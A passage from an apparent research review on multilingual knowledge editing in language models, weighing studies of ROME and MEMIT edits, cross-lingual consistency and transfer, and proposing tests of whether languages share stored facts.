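Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *MLaKE*, go furthest. They edited Vicuna-7B and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat in five languages, and list as a key finding that language models use "distinct parameter sets" for knowledge in different languages. (The single-step questions in MLaKE are parallel across the languages and the multi-step ones aren't, which explains why other papers describe the set in conflicting ways.)

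They tested this by comparing the neurons that edits changed most in each language, using the top 100 for MEMIT and the top 200 for StableKE, a method that trains all the model's weights. The overlap was below 20% for every pair of languages, though higher between related ones.

An overlap below 20% can still be far above chance. Each MLP layer in Vicuna-7B has about 11,000 neurons, so two random sets of 100 from one layer would share about one neuron on average, or 1%. An overlap of 10% would be ten times that. The comparison also shows which neurons the edits changed, not where the model stored the old facts. MEMIT calculates its change from the subject's name, so it can change different neurons when the name is in Chinese, even if both languages share the underlying fact.

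Hu and colleagues write more cautiously that their Chinese and English results suggest storage in separate subspaces, and that this challenges the interlingua hypothesis "in the context of parameter editing". Elsewhere they call the lack of transfer a fundamental property of the editing mechanism, which could be true even if the two languages shared storage. They acknowledge that their analysis of the weights covers only one layer and one class of methods.

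Verma and colleagues treat transfer between languages as a prediction of the interlingua hypothesis, but limit their main conclusion to what locate-then-edit methods can achieve. In their survey, Durrani and colleagues call the misalignment between languages inside a model "language anisotropy". The term describes how a model arranges its representations and doesn't specify how many copies of a fact the model has.

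### An edit may not change the stored fact

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layers by tracing where a model recalls facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the success of ROME edits confirms that the facts are stored there. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. For each fact, they also made a ROME edit at the corresponding layer and measured how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

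If an edit works by changing a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where restoring the outputs has the greatest effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between this effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

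One reason for the weak correlation is that nearly all the edits succeeded. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible rise on average, which left little variation for tracing to explain. These high scores also weaken the argument about storage, because if an edit can replace the answer from almost any layer, its success at one layer doesn't show that the model kept the old fact there. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute. Tracing also added little explanatory power with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact rather than replace it.

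These experiments were all in English, but the idea of an override matters for other languages, because an override can work in one language only. Suppose that a model stores Feynman's marriage once, in its early layers. By layer 20, the key for his name has three coordinates, one for Feynman himself, one for English text and one for Italian text:

| Where the model stores the old fact | English key at layer 20 | Italian key at layer 20 | Share of an English edit that Italian retrieves |
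|---|---|---|---|
| Once, for both languages | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Twice, once for each language | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The last column uses the formula for a ROME edit, with the identity matrix in place of C. In the first row, an English edit at layer 20 has little effect in Italian, so the model still answers "Mary Louise Bell" from the shared store. In the second row, the model has two separate records, but the English edit comes after both and probably overrides them. So we can't tell from transfer alone whether storage is shared or separate.

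Wei and colleagues found that MEMIT's accuracy in English fell from 60.7% to 4.9% when it used the last token of the sentence instead of the last token of the subject's name. The unedited model stored those facts the same way in both tests, so the choice of token caused the drop.

When Wei and colleagues made and tested MEMIT edits to Vicuna in Chinese, only 3.7% succeeded. We can't use edits that fail in the language they were made in to determine whether two languages share a store. Wei and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the tokenizer, which splits Chinese subjects into an average of 11.8 tokens and English subjects into 4.0. Vicuna is also weaker in Chinese generally, so the tokenizer may not be the main cause.

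### Recall has several stages

Answering a factual question takes several steps, and the language may matter in only some of them. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied this in three multilingual models: XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. They ran an English question through the model and copied the hidden state at its last token. Then they inserted it at the last token of a different question, at the same layer, and let the model continue. These examples illustrate the outcomes they looked for:

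| English question that supplies the state | Question that receives it | Answer | What the copied state contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation "capital", but no answer yet |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | París | The relation, but not the output language |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | Berlin, spelled as in English | The relation and the output language |

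In XGLM and EuroLLM, which generate text the same way as Llama, the relation reached the last token first, then the output language, and finally the answer. In mT5, which processes the question in a separate part of the network, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues mention that Clément Dumas and others had already used this technique on a translation task and found language-independent concepts, but concluded that the model determines the output language first.

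In the last row, a state from an English question extracts "Berlin" from the model's representation of the Spanish word "Alemania". Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent subjects and relations in a largely language-independent way, and that only answer extraction depends on the language. This is good evidence that models don't have a completely separate system for each language.

The model may still store a fact more than once. One set of weights could respond to "Germany" and another to "Alemania", with both adding the information about Berlin to the hidden state in the same format. Swapping the last-token state would then work just as well. The experiments also used only facts that the models answered correctly and left out languages with too few of them, such as Japanese and Hebrew in EuroLLM, so they provide little evidence about facts that a model knows in only one language.

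Later layers may use only a few directions of the subject's hidden state, while ROME's key reflects many more. This could explain how these results fit with the finding that Hindi questions retrieve very little of an English edit. In the first row of the invented example, the English and Italian keys have the same first coordinate, the one for Feynman. A later layer that reads only this coordinate gets the same information in both languages, even though the Italian key retrieves just 0.2 of the edit.

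Fierro and colleagues also found that in XGLM and EuroLLM, late MLP layers do much of the answer extraction in most languages, while attention does more of it in English. They recommend that editing methods consider these late MLPs as well as the early ones.

### Knowing the person without producing the name

An edit can also fail when the model has to write the answer. ROME's search may find a vector that promotes the English spelling of "Gweneth Howarth" without representing the woman. If so, the edit's failure in Hindi would not be evidence of how the model stores facts it learned in training.

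Asking the model to choose between two names avoids the spelling problem. The tester asks the edited model in Hindi whether Feynman married Gweneth Howarth or Mary Louise Bell, gives both names in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and has the model reply with A or B. The tester should vary the order of the names and include the usual controls, which are the unedited model's answers and a question about another physicist's wife.

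Beniwal and colleagues' fact-checking test also required only a label, but its edits changed too many unrelated answers to settle the question.

### Agreement between languages before the edit

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, found that new facts were more likely to reach languages whose answers were already consistent with those in the edit language. We wouldn't expect this if the model's ways of storing facts in different languages had nothing in common.

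They measured consistency with RankC, a score that compares how a model ranks candidate answers in two languages, whether or not the answers are right. Suppose that the unedited model ranks three candidates for Feynman's wife like this:

| Rank | English | Italian | Overlap of the lists down to this rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary Louise Bell | Arline Greenbaum | 0 | 0.665 |
| 2 | Arline Greenbaum | Mary Louise Bell | 1 | 0.245 |
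| 3 | Gweneth Howarth | Gweneth Howarth | 1 | 0.090 |

The weights fall by a factor of e (about 2.72) with each rank and add up to 1. Multiplying each overlap by its weight and adding the results gives a RankC of about 0.33. The disagreement over the first candidate lowers the score by two-thirds, although the rest of the ranking is nearly the same.

Average consistency was low and did not visibly depend on model size. It was higher between related languages, but it correlated notably more strongly with shared vocabulary. Qi and colleagues suggest that facts may spread between languages mainly through shared word embeddings, the vectors a model starts from when it processes each token. On this account, English and Italian questions about Feynman retrieve the same stored fact because they contain the same name. That could explain both the consistency and the transfer without a deeper shared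 representation.

### Consistent answers without transfer

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) show in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* that consistency between languages and transfer of edits do not always occur together. They built CLIKE, a set of about 35,000 facts in 13 languages, and tested models with 7 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, they measured consistency as the share of facts known in the first language that the model also knows in the second. Then they edited 500 known facts per language, mainly with MEMIT, and counted how many of the successful edits also produced the new answer in the second language.

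| Model and language pairs | Consistency | Edits that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B, different scripts | 36% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B, same script | 54.7% | 37.6% |

Ifergan and colleagues conclude that consistent answers across languages don't necessarily come from a shared representation, and that a common script is a dominant factor in sharing. But they define sharing as the transfer of edits, so their study can't independently support the claim that failed transfer reveals separate storage. The study does show that a model can give the same correct answer in two languages while an edit in one language leaves the answer in the other unchanged.

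The measure may also understate how often languages share facts. Before each edit, the model had to answer correctly in the edit language, but not in the test language. If edits transfer only when the original answer was correct in both languages, the transfer rate among those edits was about 23% in BLOOM (8.4/36) and 69% in Mistral (37.6/54.7). Transfer between scripts is still much weaker, though the two figures come from different models. The new answer also had to match exactly, which is easier when both languages spell a name the same way.

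This correction matters even more for Hebrew-Mistral, a version of Mistral with further training in Hebrew and English. Hebrew edits worked in Hebrew 90% of the time, but only 10% of the successful ones carried over to English. The model knew just 13% of its Hebrew facts in English, so the low transfer rate is weaker evidence for separate stores than it appears. On the same assumption, about three-quarters of the Hebrew edits that could carry over did so (10/13). For edits from English to Hebrew, the share was one-third (6/18).

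A shared script doesn't explain all transfer between languages. Ifergan and colleagues group Hindi and Bengali under Devanagari, but Bengali has its own script, so the relatively high transfer between them in BLOOM and Mistral must have another cause. Italian and Hindi also use different scripts, yet 28% of edits made in Italian carried over to Hindi in BLOOM.

High consistency may also reflect how well known a fact is. When a model recalled a fact in a language written in Cyrillic, it also recalled it in one written in Latin script about 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% in the other direction. A fact that a model can recall even in Ukrainian probably appears in many texts, so the model could have learned it separately in several languages.

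*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, in each of the languages examined, the model recalled facts better if they appeared more often in its training text. In Russian, recall was almost perfect for facts with more than 1,000 occurrences. Learning facts separately in each language would produce this pattern, but so could a shared store, because facts that are common in Russian texts are often common in English ones too.

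The gaps between languages in what a model knows are harder to reconcile with a single store that every language can use freely. Across four models, Ifergan and colleagues found that a model knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in its best language and 11.8% in an average one. (The abstract reports a possible gain of up to 150% for the best language, but these averages imply about 54%.) If every language could fully use the same store, the three numbers should be much closer. But a model may store a fact and still be unable to retrieve it from a Hindi question or write the answer in Hindi, so the gaps don't show that the fact is absent.

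Models may also store facts in a mixture of shared and separate parts. *MEMLA* (2024) distinguishes language-specific knowledge neurons from language-independent ones and uses both to guide edits. A model with both kinds would recall a fact partly through neurons shared across languages, and the argument from failed transfer does not account for this possibility.

### The same failure within English

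Edits also fail on reworded English questions, as most fine-tuned edits to GPT2-XL did in Cao and colleagues' tests. The usual explanation is that the edit was too closely tied to one wording. Nobody concluded that the model keeps separate records for "Richard Feynman's wife is" and "Richard Feynman was married to". The same explanation should apply to an edit that fails in Italian, unless languages differ from wordings in some relevant way.

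Failures across languages and across paraphrases may differ in the size of the loss. Hindi, Urdu and Chinese need a change to the layer's output that differs more from the English change than a paraphrase's does, but German is similar to a reversed English sentence in this respect. This difference is one of degree, and it doesn't show a point at which the model has two separate stores instead of one.

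A model can also know a fact in one language and not in another before anyone edits it. But Ifergan and colleagues found that every model's performance varied across paraphrases even within a single language, so they counted a fact as known if the model answered any of three versions correctly.

The best reason to treat languages differently from paraphrases is how models learn. English articles use both "wife" and "married to" next to the same name, so a model has many chances to connect the phrases. Hindi articles about Feynman are separate documents, with his name in a different script. A model could learn about his marriage in both languages without connecting the two.

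This makes separate storage more plausible for languages than for paraphrases, but facts may be separated by name rather than by language. Richard Feynman's name is spelled the same in English and Italian, while a model trained on English might learn some facts about Mark Twain and others about Samuel Clemens without connecting them. Testers could edit facts in English and then ask three kinds of question: English questions that use a different name for the subject, Italian questions that use the same name, and Hindi questions. If the edits fail on the first kind as often as on the third, the change of name may matter more than the change of language.

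### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

There are three main possibilities. All languages may reach one shared store in the same way. Each language may have its own store. Or there may be a shared store that each language reaches by its own route, with different computations to recognize the subject or to write the answer. The following tests assume that the unedited model knows the fact in English and Hindi, and that edits work in both when made directly:

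| Test | One shared store | Separate stores | Shared store, separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the weights that the English answer depends on, then ask in Hindi | Hindi fails too | Hindi still works | Hindi fails only if those weights belong to the store |
| Train the model on ordinary English text about a new fact, then ask in Hindi | Right | Wrong | Right, if Hindi already has a route to the subject and the answer |
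| After an English edit, ask in English but write Feynman's name in Hindi | New answer | Old answer | Old answer if the routes differ in recognizing the name |
| After an English edit, have the model choose between the two names in Hindi | New answer | Old answer | New answer if only writing the name was the problem |

*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) compares an unedited model's rankings of possible answers using sentences in which only the subject changes language. Testing an edited model with such sentences would separate recognition of the name from everything else in the question. If the edit works with Feynman's Hindi name in an English question but fails when the whole question is in Hindi, something other than the name causes the failure.

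The last two tests in the table still rely on an edit, so an override could mislead the tester, as in the invented example with two stores. Disabling weights avoids this problem because it tests the original fact, which the model learned in training. The tester would look for three sets of weights: one that stops only the English answer when disabled, one that stops only the Hindi answer, and one that stops both. Finding all three would favour a shared store with separate routes. Finding only the first two would favour separate stores, and finding only the third would favour a single store that all languages reach by the same route.

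The test needs two controls. First, the model must still be able to name other people's wives in both languages, because removing weights that it needs for all such questions would stop both answers without showing anything about Feynman. Second, the tester must ask reworded questions in each language. If removing some weights stops the answer to "Who is Richard Feynman's wife?" but not to "Who was Richard Feynman married to?", those weights are specific to one wording, and an answer that survives in Hindi would not be evidence of a separate Hindi store.
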